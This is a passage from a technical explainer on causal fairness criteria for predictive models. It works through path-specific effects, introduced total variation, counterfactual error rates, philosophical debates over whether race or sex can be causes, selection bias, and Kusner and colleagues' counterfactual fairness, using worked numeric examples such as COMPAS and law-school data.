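| Intensive care patients in Boston, by race | Death in hospital or a stay of more than 10 days | Riskier half of patients | Direct effect puts African-American patients lower; indirect and spurious effects also present | Direct effect in the same direction; indirect and spurious effects also present |
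| COMPAS, by race | Reoffending within two years | Probability above 50% | No significant direct effect | Significant on all three routes |
| US government employees in 2018, by sex | Salary above the median of $50,000 | Probability of at least 50% | Direct and indirect effects favour men; no significant spurious effect | Direct effect favours men; indirect and spurious effects not significant |

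In the hospital case, a positive prediction keeps a patient in the most acute care unit, so the direct effect makes African-American patients less likely to stay there. Plecko and Bareinboim report negative indirect and spurious effects and interpret them as favouring these patients. But under their definitions a negative effect should favour White patients, as it favours men in the census data, so the direction of these two effects is uncertain.

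In the COMPAS analysis, race had no significant direct effect on reoffending but did have one on Northpointe's score. That disparity did not come from the label, and it arose before any cut-off was applied. A direct effect here means any effect that doesn't pass through the listed mediators, so it could also come from other inputs associated with race.

These breakdowns bear on the business necessity defence in US law, which lets an employer use a variable associated with a protected attribute if the business needs it. Courts have had to ask which variables qualify. Plecko and Bareinboim also ask whether a cut-off may enlarge a difference that the law permits, and they propose two answers, a weak and a strong form of necessity.

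| Status of a causal route | Effect allowed on the score | Effect allowed on the margin complement |
|---|---|---|
| Not a business necessity | None | None |
| Weak necessity | Same as on the label | None |
| Strong necessity | Same as on the label | Any |

The 40-point gap in predicted default is acceptable if credit history is a strong necessity for the lender, but under weak necessity only 8 points are acceptable. Because the lender's score has two values, every cut-off produces a gap of either 0 or 40 points. To get 8 points, the lender would have to predict default at random, with a probability equal to each applicant's score. Weak necessity can thus amount to a ban on fixed cut-offs, which few institutions would accept. An auditor could more realistically ask for a limit on the cut-off's contribution to the gap.

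The published algorithm for checking these conditions needs a correction. For strong necessity, it requires equal effects on the score and the yes/no prediction, which would rule out any effect on the margin complement. It should instead compare the effects on the score and the label, as in the definition.

### Introduced total variation

Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, start from a simpler measure. Introduced total variation is the size of the group gap in average predictions minus the size of the gap in average labels:

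|E[Ŷ | A = 1] − E[Ŷ | A = 0]| − |E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0]|.

A positive value means the model has widened the gap. The measure compares only the sizes of the gaps, so it is zero if the model reverses a gap without enlarging it.

In one example, a model predicts whether applicants will pass a hiring test, using only their degree. Of the male applicants, 80% studied maths and 20% statistics, and the shares are reversed for women. Maths graduates pass 51% of the time and statistics graduates 49%, so the gap between men and women in the label is 0.012. A model trained to minimise squared error predicts 0.51 and 0.49, so its gap is also 0.012. A model trained with zero-one loss, which counts every wrong answer equally, predicts that all maths graduates will pass and all statistics graduates will fail. Its gap is 0.6, so it adds 0.588 to the gap in the label.

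Ashurst and colleagues then ask which graphs give a model an incentive to introduce a gap, meaning that every optimal predictor introduces one. With an arbitrary loss function, a graph can do this only if some input is associated with A and also improves the prediction of Y when the other inputs are known. Degree meets both conditions in the hiring example. If the best output under the loss is the average label given the inputs, as with squared error and cross-entropy (a common loss for classifiers), A must also be absent from the inputs and would have to improve the prediction if added.

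The hiring model fails the last condition because gender does not improve the prediction once the degree is known. An auditor can check all these conditions before the model is built, but they can only rule out an incentive to widen the gap. A graph can meet all the conditions without creating that incentive.

They also imply that adding A as an input removes the incentive under these losses. The average prediction in each group then equals that group's average label, as in the basketball regression. This holds for any causal graph, unlike the theorem about direct and indirect effects.

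A second example shows a drawback of this remedy. A model uses an earlier test to predict who will pass a music exam. Half of the women and half of the men have high aptitude. People with high aptitude pass the exam 95% of the time and others 5%, so men and women pass equally often. But the earlier test is biased. It passes all the men with high aptitude but only 90% of the women with high aptitude, and 5% of people with low aptitude. If the test is the only input, the best predictor's average score is about 4 percentage points higher for men than for women. If gender is added as an input, the averages are equal.

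| Earlier test | Score without gender | Score with gender, women | Score with gender, men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 0.095 | 0.136 | 0.050 |
| Passed | 0.905 | 0.903 | 0.907 |

Ashurst and colleagues give 0.01 for men who failed, but these men all have low aptitude and pass the exam 5% of the time. The change helps women who failed the earlier test and slightly hurts women who passed it, and they acknowledge that the women who passed may find this unfair.

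The averages are equal because two effects cancel. If the women kept their test results but the model treated them as men, their average score would fall by about 4.3 points. If they then received men's test results, it would rise by the same amount. Gender has no effect on the exam, so the model has added both effects. The earlier test is a noisy record of aptitude, and the theorem fails here for the same reason as in the basketball example. A cut-off of 0.5 would also undo the remedy, because it would pass exactly the people who passed the earlier test, 47.5% of women and 52.5% of men.

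Ashurst and colleagues compare the effects of A on Ŷ and Y along chosen routes, because the total effect can hide effects along individual routes. Suppose reviewers give a CV 5 points whether the degree is in maths or statistics, then unfairly add 1 point for men and subtract 1 for women. Men are 80% of the mathematicians, and women 80% of the statisticians. A model trained on these scores with only the degree as input predicts 5.6 for maths and 4.4 for statistics. The gap between men and women shrinks from 2 points in the scores to 0.72 in the predictions, so introduced total variation is −1.28. But the whole 0.72 comes through the degree, which had no effect on the reviewers' scores.

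An auditor who approved the use of degrees after studying the reviewers would have to reconsider. If this model received gender as an input, it would stop penalising statistics degrees, but it would reproduce the reviewers' full 2-point gap as a direct effect of gender.

To find out how often models introduce a gap, Ashurst and colleagues generated two sets of 1,000 random causal models with six variables each. Introduced total variation exceeded 0.01 under zero-one loss in 20% of the models that met the conditions for an arbitrary loss. It exceeded 0.01 under a loss of the better-behaved kind in 16% of the models that met the stricter conditions. Real data don't come from random graphs, so these figures mainly show that the examples are not isolated cases.

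### Disparities in error rates

Equalized odds compares people who have the same label. Ashurst and colleagues show that it is only a partial test of whether a model has added disparity. For a yes/no label, a predictor that satisfies equalized odds cannot widen the gap between groups. But a predictor can violate equalized odds without widening the gap, as the hiring model trained with squared error does.

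Equalized odds, like the other group criteria, cannot reveal which causal route produced a violation. To identify the route, Zhang and Bareinboim's *Equality of Opportunity in Classification* divides a gap in error rates into three counterfactual error rates. One such gap is in the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffending defendants whom a classifier flags.

- Direct: how would the classifier's output change if it received A = 1, while the other inputs stayed as they are?
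- Indirect: how would it change if A stayed at 0, but the mediators took the values they would have had for the same person as a non-reoffender in group 1?
- Spurious: with A set to 0 for everyone, how do the outputs for non-reoffenders from the two groups differ?

Each question holds the label fixed, because if a change turned some people into reoffenders, the question would no longer be about false positives. The three parts add up to the gap in error rates, once each is given a plus or minus sign according to the direction of its change.

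In an experiment with synthetic data, Zhang and Bareinboim trained one classifier without constraints, one constrained to halve the gap in error rates, and one constrained to halve each causal part of that gap.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Gap in false positive rate | Direct part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 90.4% | −0.476 | 0.381 |
| Gap halved | 90.4% | −0.238 | 0.620 |
| Each causal part halved | 90.1% | −0.238 | 0.191 |

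The classifier came closer to equalized odds by relying more on the protected attribute. Halving the gap raised the direct effect by more than half, because the direct effect offset the other effects, which ran in the opposite direction.

On the COMPAS data, they could not estimate the direct part for classifiers that used prior convictions, because prior convictions also influence the label, which violates a condition for their formulas. They removed this input and trained a classifier with almost no direct part (−0.001). Its accuracy was 72.1%, compared with 74.6% for an unconstrained classifier that used prior convictions.

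The sacrifice seems unnecessary for auditing the direct part. For someone in group 0 who did not reoffend, the inputs under "A = 0 and no reoffending" are those already on file. The auditor can therefore measure the direct part by switching A on these records and rerunning the classifier, as in the noisy-record example. Measuring the indirect and spurious parts requires the graph and its conditions.

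The sign of a counterfactual error rate is easy to misread. In *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020) consider five women who should be hired and give them the education and hobbies they would have had as men who should be hired. The model selects four of them when their gender is set to female and three when it is set to male. Because all five should be hired, the model makes fewer mistakes when it treats them as women, yet the survey describes the difference of 1/5 as a higher direct error rate for women.

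### Checks for inherited and added disparities

An auditor with the model and a set of labelled records can look for the source of a disparity in six steps. The first three need no causal graph.

1. Measure the gap between groups in the label, the score and the yes/no prediction, using records that the model did not train on. For the lender these gaps are 8, 8 and 40 points, so the cut-off is responsible for the increase. A gap that first grows between the label and the score suggests a missing input, a poor fit or outdated training data.
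2. Check whether A still helps to predict the label once the score is known, especially among people with similar Z and W. If it does, the score is not the best one and its effects may differ from the label's.
3. Switch A alone on every record, and compare the average change in the score with the average change in the prediction. The difference is the cut-off's contribution to the direct effect.
4. Estimate the direct, indirect and spurious effects on Y, S and M from a single graph. Matching totals are not enough, because effects along different routes can cancel, as they did in the music example.
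5. Repeat the calculation for several plausible cut-offs, and find out whose predictions change. In the COMPAS data, Plecko and Bareinboim found that a small minority of people accounted for the direct effect.
6. Ask how each mediator got into the file, and obtain a more accurate measurement for a sample of people if possible. If the direct effect on the score shrinks when the model is retrained with the better measurement, some of it probably came from noise in the records, as in the basketball model.

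## What the causal model and a change of race or sex represent

Two auditors can draw the same causal graph but mean different things by it. They can also disagree about whether race or sex can be a cause.

### Three readings of one graph

Tang and colleagues distinguish three readings of a causal model. An algorithm may have recovered it from the data, someone may believe it because of background knowledge, or it may describe an ideal world without discrimination.

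The first two readings describe the world as it is. In the basketball chain from gender (A) through height (B) and position (C) to points (Y), an algorithm could discover that height is unrelated to points among players in the same position. But the reversed chain, from points to gender, would produce the same pattern, so someone has to specify that gender comes first. Neither reading shows which arrows are objectionable. Tang and colleagues point out that A → B → C may be harmless when it links gender, height and position, but not when it links nationality, favourite colour and reckless driving.

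Suppose an auditor thinks coaches should not assign positions by height, and deletes the arrow from B to C. The graph then describes the auditor's ideal league. In this graph, position no longer descends from gender, so the auditor finds that the predictor Ŷ = C satisfies counterfactual fairness and approves it. But in the actual league, changing a player's gender still changes position and therefore the prediction, so the predictor fails.

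The opposite mistake is to treat a factual graph as an ideal one, and so accept every effect of height on position because the graph contains that arrow. It is safer to compute effects on the factual graph and keep a separate list of the arrows that seem unjust. An ideal graph can still serve as a target, but someone has to choose its equation for position, because data from the actual league cannot supply it.

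### Whether sex causes its supposed effects

All these graphs have an arrow from gender to height. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that many of the arrows researchers draw from sex are not causal. They dispute modularity, the assumption that an auditor can change one mechanism in a model and leave the others as they were. Calculating Y(1, W(0)), the outcome if A changed but the mediators did not, requires this assumption.

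They start with religion. They think being Catholic neither causes a belief in papal infallibility nor is caused by it, because the doctrine is part of what Catholicism is. Causes come before their effects, as when a thrown rock breaks a window, but the parts of a thing exist at the same time as the whole. A water molecule that loses a hydrogen atom becomes a hydroxide ion, not water with one property changed. In a modular model, every Catholic could replace Sunday Mass with a Saturday service at a temple while "Catholic" kept its present meaning and all its other effects.

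Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this to admissions at Berkeley, where more men than women apply to mathematics and people associate the subject with men. They think these facts are part of what sex is as a social status, so department choice is not a separate effect of sex. They would reject the earlier Berkeley model's split into a direct effect of zero and an indirect effect of −14 points, because it assumes that sex would mean the same thing if women chose departments as men do.

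They also argue that the supposed indirect effects are what make a direct effect discriminatory. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them is being irrational and unkind, but is not discriminating in the sense that concerns the law. The rejections would be discrimination in that sense if society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and treated them differently in many other ways. A calculation that removes such patterns therefore also removes the reason to worry about the direct effect.

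Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that individuals vary. For example, a Catholic can reject papal infallibility, and a decision-maker can be told so. Their objection concerns the social category, so an auditor can still change the sex field on a record and rerun a model without assuming anything about what sex means. But they object to concluding from an unchanged output that the model does not discriminate.

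How far the objection extends is less clear. When a bank sees an applicant's race and then refuses a loan, the refusal follows the classification and looks like an ordinary effect. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not explain how to tell constituents from effects. They propose diagrams of what constitutes a category, which would help people ask how its meaning would change if its parts changed. They acknowledge that people would still need a moral theory to determine which treatment is wrong, and they offer no procedure for judging a particular model.

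### What race would have to be

In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) consider the claim that Nora would not have been denied admission if she had not been Latina. They examine three theories of race to see which could make sense of this claim.

- Biological essentialism treats race as an inherited physical trait. It allows the counterfactual, but they consider it scientifically outdated and potentially harmful.
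- Racial scepticism denies that races exist, which leaves nothing to change.
- Social constructivism holds that history and power created the categories. Kasirzadeh and Smart think that race in this sense arguably cannot vary apart from the struggle against injustice that gives the concept its purpose.

The argument against the constructivist option is weak. A category with social origins can still have rules of membership, and we can ask what would have happened to someone if they had belonged to a different category under those rules.

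Kasirzadeh and Smart also misstate the criterion they criticise. Counterfactual fairness compares one person's predictions under two values of A, a and a′. Their formula instead compares different people who share the features x, some observed with a and others with a′. That comparison is purely statistical, and it reverses the verdicts in the car insurance example. The fair predictor X − A would fail, because it gives different predictions for two people who have the same taste in cars but differ in A, and the unfair regression on X alone would pass.

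The criterion fixes only what race does not affect, so schooling and income may change along with race. They similarly describe it as fixing everything about a person except race, but it is closer to the constructivist picture than they allow. Their questions for designers remain useful, especially whom the designers consulted about race and what the designers lose by turning it into a variable.

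### Replies that keep the counterfactual

Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of the dispute when they called an intervention on race or sex "a notational shortcut" for many specific interventions. Each of these might be possible even if nobody could carry them all out together. For a loan applicant, they might include a different decision by an earlier lender, a different school and a different landlord. An auditor who draws an arrow from race to credit history should then be able to name some of the events the arrow stands for.

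They add that experiments can change one aspect of race, such as how an employer perceives it, by randomising the names on job applications. Kasirzadeh and Smart object that there is no universally agreed perception of race. But the experiment can work without such agreement, as long as employers respond to the names. Its limitation is that it measures only the effect of one cue at one moment.

Silva uses the phrase "old favorite zombie" for the argument that race has many aspects, that no single intervention controls all of them, and that therefore no aspect of race can meaningfully be a cause. He is right that the conclusion does not follow. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make a different claim, that some supposed effects of a category are parts of it, and Silva does not answer it in his brief footnote.

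Other researchers define the effect of race as an effect on the person who makes the decision. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, uses the example of a prosecutor who reads a file giving an arrestee's race, prior record and place of arrest. One comparison holds the place fixed, with a Black and a White person both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. Another lets the place vary with race, comparing a Black arrestee in Brownsville with a White arrestee on the wealthy Upper East Side. Leavitt argues that both are well-defined effects of race on the prosecutor. Membership in a racial category depends on actual or presumed descent, so a White arrestee in Brownsville is unusual but still White.

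The choice of whether to hold other traits equal can change a finding. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning to see whether Hispanic voters favoured Hispanic candidates. The effect was indistinguishable from zero when the candidates' other traits were held equal, but Hispanic voters did favour Hispanic candidates when those traits varied with ethnicity.

The same two comparisons give different results for the lender's model, whose only input is credit history. Changing only the group on each record doesn't change any predictions, so the all-else-equal effect is zero. If each group keeps its own mix of histories, the effect is −40 points, which is the gap between the groups. A model applies the same function to every record, so this second effect always equals the model's departure from demographic parity. It doesn't explain why group 0 has shorter histories.

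*Causal abstraction* offers another reply to the constitution objection. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) treats race as a higher-level variable that summarises a person's appearance, ancestry and social conditions. Race then does not cause them, but questions about what would happen if it were different still have answers. But many combinations of these features could correspond to the same race, so an auditor would have to choose which one replaces the person's actual combination.

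These views permit different arrows in the lender's graph.

| View | Arrows an auditor may draw | What the auditor can calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Race as a cause of later features | From race to credit history, and to Ŷ if race is an input | Total, direct and indirect effects |
| Race as shorthand (Kusner and colleagues) | The same, with each arrow standing for specific events | The same effects, if the auditor can name the events |
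| Race as partly constituted by its supposed effects (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann) | None from race to the features that constitute it | No split between direct and indirect effects through those features |
| Race as perceived at the decision | From a cue to perceived race to the decision, but not to earlier events | The effect of the perception on a human decision |
| Race as an abstraction | From appearance, ancestry and social conditions to outcomes | The effect of race, once the auditor specifies the new conditions |

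### Who is in the data

An auditor who accepts arrows from A still has to decide how A relates to everything it does not cause. The usual assumption is that A is unconfounded, meaning that the features people would have with A = a have the same distribution in every group. A randomised trial guarantees this for a treatment because it assigns the treatment at random. In a causal model, the assumption holds if A has no causes in the graph and shares no hidden causes with other variables, and if the background variables are independent.

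In *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) found that almost all the causal fairness models they examined relied on this assumption. They accept it as approximately true for birth sex in a whole population. But data on law school applicants cover only people who went to college, took the entrance test and applied. The assumption then implies that if the men who applied had been born female, they would look just like the women who applied. In the 1950s, many male applicants would probably never have reached college if they had been born female.

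They give the example of a disability that halves the time a person can study. Someone who gets far enough to apply despite it is probably exceptional. Yet under a model that assumes A is unconfounded among applicants, the same person without the disability would be an average applicant.

For example, suppose that scores without the disability would be spread evenly from 20 to 100 across the population, that the disability lowers the score of anyone who has it by 20 points, and that everyone who scores at least 60 applies. Applicants without the disability then score between 60 and 100, with an average of 80. Applicants with it score between 60 and 80, with an average of 70, but would have averaged 90 without it. An auditor who compared the two groups of applicants would estimate that the disability lowers scores by 10 points, half its true effect.

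Silva replies that a counterfactually fair predictor does recognise the exceptional candidate. His predictor combines the scores a person would get with and without the disability, giving each a positive weight. Suppose two candidates scored 70 and only one has the disability. If the disability never raises a score, the candidate who has it would have scored at least 70 without it, and the other would have scored at most 70 with it. The candidate with the disability therefore receives a prediction at least as high as the other's.

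That is correct, but Fawkes and colleagues compare the candidate with a different person. The table gives both scores equal weight. The fitted model assumes that A is unconfounded among applicants and matches people by their rank within their own group.

| Candidate | Prediction from the true model | Prediction from the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| With the disability, scored 70 | 80 | 75 |
| Without it, scored 70 | 60 | 67.5 |
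| Without it, scored 80 (the average) | 70 | 75 |

Silva's ranking of the two candidates who scored 70 holds under both models. But under the fitted model, the exceptional candidate only ties with the average applicant without the disability, as Fawkes and colleagues feared. The criterion works as Silva describes if the causal model is right, but selection makes the usual model wrong.

Fawkes and colleagues prove that the assumption still holds after selection only under a strict condition. If changing A would double a group's overall chance of being in the data, it must also double the chance for people in that group with any given set of features. In the example, removing the disability would raise the group's overall chance from 25% to 50%. But someone with the disability who scores 70 is already certain to apply, so their chance cannot double.

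This gives auditors a test that can refute the assumption but not confirm it. The assumption fails if some people in the less-selected group have a chance of inclusion above the ratio of the two groups' overall rates. For women in the Adult income dataset, Fawkes and colleagues calculate a ratio of about 0.475. The dataset includes everyone in the census who met certain rules, such as working more than zero hours, so women who met them had an inclusion probability of 1, which is above the ratio. A full census or a random sample of the population would avoid the problem.

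Silva agrees that selection bias is extremely important, and adds that it often changes between training and use. A conclusion about last year's applicants may therefore not hold for this year's.

Race is harder still because a child's race is associated from birth with the family's education, wealth and neighbourhood. Fawkes and colleagues leave race out of their formal argument for this reason. A constructivist may count these circumstances as part of race. If they are not part of race, they confound its effects, and an auditor has to measure them and include them in the covariates, Z.

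An auditor can instead imagine that an applicant's sex differs only at the moment of application. Grades and test scores are already fixed by then, so the auditor changes A on the record and reruns the model. This avoids the selection problem, and it is the part of an audit that the constitution objection still allows. But the test always shows zero effect for a model that does not take A as an input, however strongly the other inputs reflect A.

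### Whether to protect the causes of A

Silva thinks part of the disagreement comes from a misreading of the original paper by Fawkes and colleagues. They write that counterfactual fairness explicitly requires the protected attributes to include their own causes, a property called ancestral closure. The formal definition in the original paper, by Kusner and colleagues, contains no such condition, and the paper allows a predictor to use an unprotected cause of a protected attribute. Kusner and colleagues add that if this seems counterintuitive, the fault lies in the choice of protected attributes, and that "typically we should expect" the set to include its causes. For example, anyone who protects race should also protect the mother's race. Closure is therefore a recommendation, and Silva takes responsibility for the confusing way the original paragraph presents it.

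Protecting the causes of a protected attribute as well is often a good recommendation. Suppose 95% of people in each group have a mother from the same group, and a lender rejects everyone whose mother belongs to group 0. The lender rejects 95% of group 0 and 5% of group 1. Changing an applicant's own group would not change the mother's, so the rule is counterfactually fair if only the applicant's group is protected. In other cases, protecting the causes would forbid too much. Age causes many disabilities, so a pension scheme that protects disability would also have to protect age, which it may have good reasons to use.

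Dropping closure does not justify assuming that A is unconfounded. The mother's race may affect both the child's race and where the child grows up, which makes it a confounder if it is left unprotected. Protecting it creates the same problem for the mother's race, which, as Fawkes and colleagues note, is associated with the same family circumstances one generation earlier.

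## Testing and building a counterfactually fair predictor

Once an auditor has a causal model and has decided which attributes to protect, testing a prediction for counterfactual fairness is mostly arithmetic. Building a predictor that passes is harder because it requires information about people's background variables, U, which no institution records.

### The definition, symbol by symbol

Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and protected attribute a,

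P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other value a′ that A could take.

- X stands for the recorded features other than A, and x for this person's values.
- The evidence, X = x and A = a, is the same on both sides, so both sides describe the same person.
- Ŷ(a) is the prediction with A at its actual value.
- Ŷ(a′) is the prediction the person would have received if A had been a′. Any feature that A influences changes too.
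- The equation compares probabilities because the evidence may fit several values of U.

The label is not part of the evidence, because nobody knows whether applicants will default when a lender scores them.

If a model always returns the same output for the same inputs, the left side of the definition assigns probability 1 to the model's actual output. The right side must do the same, so the counterfactual output must equal the actual output for every value of U that fits the record.

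To run the test, an auditor infers U from the record, changes A, recalculates the features that A affects, and runs the predictor on the altered record. The auditor needs the causal model for every step except the last. If the causal model includes the label, past labels can help the auditor estimate the model's equations and so infer U, but the test result applies only to Ŷ.

### The red car in numbers

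In the red-car example, an insurer predicts accidents, Y, and aggressive driving, U, causes both accidents and a taste for red cars, X:

X = A + U,  Y = U.

A is 0 or 1 with equal chance, so its variance is 0.25. U has mean 0 and variance 1. The slope in a regression of Y on X alone is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X, or 1/1.25 = 0.8. Since X has mean 0.5, the prediction is 0.8X − 0.4.

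A driver in group 0 with X = 1 must have U = 1, and the prediction is 0.4. In group 1, the same driver would have had X = 2 and a prediction of 1.2. The prediction rises by 0.8, although the driver would have had just as many accidents.

The regression on both X and A returns X − A, which passes the counterfactual fairness test despite its direct arrow from A. The driver's prediction is 1 − 0 = 1 in group 0 and 2 − 1 = 1 in group 1. Withholding A made the model both less fair and less accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.2 instead of 0.

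Adding A as an input works here only because A does not affect the label. Kusner and colleagues give two cases in which A does affect the label, again with X = A + U. In the first, a city predicts arrests from where people live, and policing levels in a neighbourhood affect arrests directly, so Y = U + X. In the second, a university predicts its students' later success, and discrimination affects success directly, so Y = U + A.

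| Case | Label | Effect of changing A, regression on X | Effect of changing A, regression on X and A | Lowest error of a predictor that uses only U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red car | U | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Arrests | U + X | 1.8 | 1 | 0.25 |
| University | U + A | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

The regression on X and A predicts the label perfectly in all three cases. In the last two, a perfect prediction has to reproduce the effect of A on the label, so it cannot be counterfactually fair. (The published formulas for these two cases have the wrong coefficient on U, but the coefficient on A, which decides the verdict, is right.)

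### Why changing A on the record is a different test

An auditor without a causal model might switch A on the driver's record and leave X at 1. This measures only the direct effect of A, so the fair predictor, X − A, would fail the audit and the unfair one would pass.

A more sophisticated-looking formula has the same problem. The average causal effect of A given X is

E[Ŷ | do(A = 1), X = x] − E[Ŷ | do(A = 0), X = x].

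Kusner and colleagues point out that this effect can be nonzero even when the predictor is counterfactually fair. Among people with X = 1, those with A set to 0 must have U = 1, and those with A set to 1 must have U = 0. The fair predictor gives the first group 1 and the second group 0, so the effect is −1. But the second group consists of different, calmer drivers, who share the first group's taste for red cars only because their A is 1. For any one driver, changing A also changes X, and the prediction stays the same.

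For a predictor computed from X and A, this average effect always equals the number an auditor gets by switching A on the record. Holding X at x blocks every path from A to the prediction that runs through the features, so the formula does not test the whole effect of A, even though it contains a "do".

### Predictors built from non-descendants

The simplest way to pass the test is to build the predictor only from variables that A does not influence. Kusner and colleagues prove as a lemma that any function of these variables, the non-descendants of A, is counterfactually fair.

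The proof follows the three steps of a counterfactual calculation. Let W be a non-descendant of A. Abduction uses the evidence to give a distribution for U, which is the same for both counterfactual values of A. Action replaces only the equation for A. Prediction then calculates W from its ancestors, which do not include A. W therefore has the same distribution whether A is set to a or a′, and so does any function of W and other non-descendants.

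Background variables count as non-descendants of A because nothing in the model causes them, so any predictor that uses only U is counterfactually fair. The converse of the lemma is false, since X − A is counterfactually fair even though X is a descendant of A. But this holds only if the equation for X is exactly right. If being in group 1 raised X by 1.1 instead of 1, changing A would change the prediction by 0.1.

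Kusner and colleagues turn the lemma into a training algorithm called FairLearning. It takes a causal model as given.

1. For each past record, draw several values of U from its distribution given that person's x and a.
2. Make one copy of the record for each draw, and add the drawn value to it.
3. Train a predictor g to predict the label from the drawn U and any non-descendants of A in the file.
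4. For a new person, average g over the distribution of U given x and a, and report the average.

The algorithm trains g on labels that may reflect past discrimination. It relies on g having no inputs that would let g reproduce an effect of A.

The last step has a gap. The lemma applies to g(U), but the institution uses the reported average, which depends on x and a. Suppose U is uniform between 0 and 1 and g(U) = U. The file shows only whether people passed an exam, which takes a U above 0.5 in group 0 and above 0.3 in group 1. Someone in group 0 who passed has a U between 0.5 and 1, so the algorithm reports the average, 0.75. Had they been in group 1, they would also have passed, but the algorithm would have reported 0.65, the average of U between 0.3 and 1. The reported average is therefore not counterfactually fair, even though g(U) is.

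Kusner and colleagues discuss the case where the record leaves U uncertain, and they treat the dependence on A as a comparison between different people. In this example, the dependence is a difference for one person. The problem does not arise if X and A determine U exactly. Otherwise, an auditor should test the number the institution actually uses.

### Three levels of assumption

How much of the causal model a builder has to specify depends on which inputs the predictor uses. Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels.

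**Level 1** uses only recorded features that are not descendants of A. The builder needs to know which features A influences but doesn't need any equations. Race and sex influence so much that few useful features may remain. One wrong arrow can also lead the builder to use a descendant by mistake. *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which race affects education, education affects salary, and salary affects which car a person buys. A builder predicting salary who drew the last arrow backwards, from car to salary, would mistake the car for a non-descendant of race and use it.

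**Level 2** adds unobserved variables, such as knowledge or aggressiveness, that influence the features together with A and chance. The builder has to specify how they do so, and can give these variables names that the model doesn't justify. Kusner and colleagues apply this approach to 38,609 records of men whom the New York police stopped in 2014. In their model, arrests, searches and the use of force depend on race and on a single unobserved factor, "Criminality", which they assume to be independent of race. That factor is whatever the records have in common once the model has accounted for race, which could include where an officer was patrolling. They say that they do not claim a solid theoretical basis for the model.

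**Level 3** makes the model fully deterministic, for example by assuming that each feature equals a function of its causes plus an error term. The builder subtracts to find the error and uses it as an input. This extracts the most information from the features, but it depends most on untestable equations. If the assumed income equation is 40 + 10A + U, the applicant in group 0 who earns 45 has an error of 5. Under the alternative equation given earlier, the applicant would also have earned 45 in group 1, and subtraction would then give 45 − 50 = −5. A predictor built to be fair under the assumed equation would then treat this applicant very differently in the two groups if it used the error.

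A builder can relax the additive equation somewhat. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, assume only that each feature strictly increases with a single error term. People then keep their rank across groups, so someone at the 70th percentile of incomes in group 0 would have been at the 70th percentile in group 1, even if incomes there are more spread out. They developed the method for repeated decisions, such as choosing each week whether a patient at risk of misusing opioids gets an automated call or a counsellor. The assumption still rules out the alternative income equation, which reverses people's ranks, without evidence from the data.

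### The law-school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tried Levels 2 and 3 on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The task was to predict first-year grades from entrance test scores (LSAT) and earlier grades (GPA), with race and sex as protected attributes. They ruled out Level 1 because they believed race and sex affect both LSAT and GPA.

For Level 2, "Counterfactual Fairness" assumes an unobserved variable K, a student's knowledge, which is independent of race and sex. In its model, GPA and first-year grades follow normal distributions whose averages depend linearly on K, race and sex. The LSAT score follows a Poisson distribution, usually used for counts, whose average depends on the same three variables. The paper's predictor, Fair K, predicts each student's first-year grade from an estimate of K alone.

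For the Level 3 predictor, which they call Fair Add, they predicted GPA and LSAT from race and sex, subtracted these predictions from the actual scores, and used the two remainders to predict the first-year grade. They compared both fair predictors with ordinary ones, training on 80% of the data and testing on the rest.

| Predictor | Inputs | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
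| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | Remainders of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |
| Fair K | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The error of Fair Add is about 5% higher than that of the full model, and the error of Fair K is about 6% higher. The comparison doesn't include a predictor that gives every student the average grade, so it is hard to tell from these small increases how well the fair predictors distinguish between individual students.

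Nobody has real counterfactual data, so Kusner and colleagues tested fairness on simulated students. They fitted the Level 2 model to the data, simulated students from it with their actual race and sex, simulated them again with a different race or sex, and compared the distributions of predicted grades. When race changed, the full model's predictions shifted, and the unaware model's shifted less. Changing sex had little effect on either model's predictions, because in the fitted model sex had only a weak effect on GPA and almost none on LSAT.

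Kusner and colleagues anticipate the complaint that their method obviously does well in a world built from its own assumptions. They reply that researchers usually assess causal methods by simulation, to see how the methods behave with limited data when the assumptions are correct. That is a fair defence of the algorithm, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether Fair K would treat an actual law student fairly, since that depends on whether something like K exists and is independent of race. The experiment also compares whole distributions, which could match even if individual students' predictions moved in opposite directions.

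*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets* (2025) repeated the test on the law-school data and again found large disparities for the full and unaware models, and smaller ones for the counterfactual model. For students' grades in mathematics and Portuguese, the differences were fairly small for every model, so the law-school results may not be typical.

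### How much accuracy the criterion costs

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, work out the smallest possible loss of accuracy. They assume that A is independent of U and that X and A together determine U. For squared error, the loss is then

Var(A) × the average over U of (E[Y | U, A = 1] − E[Y | U, A = 0])².

The difference in brackets is how much A changes the expected label for people with the same U. In the red-car case it is zero, so requiring fairness causes no loss. In the arrests and university cases it is 1 for everyone, so the loss is 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, as in the table above.

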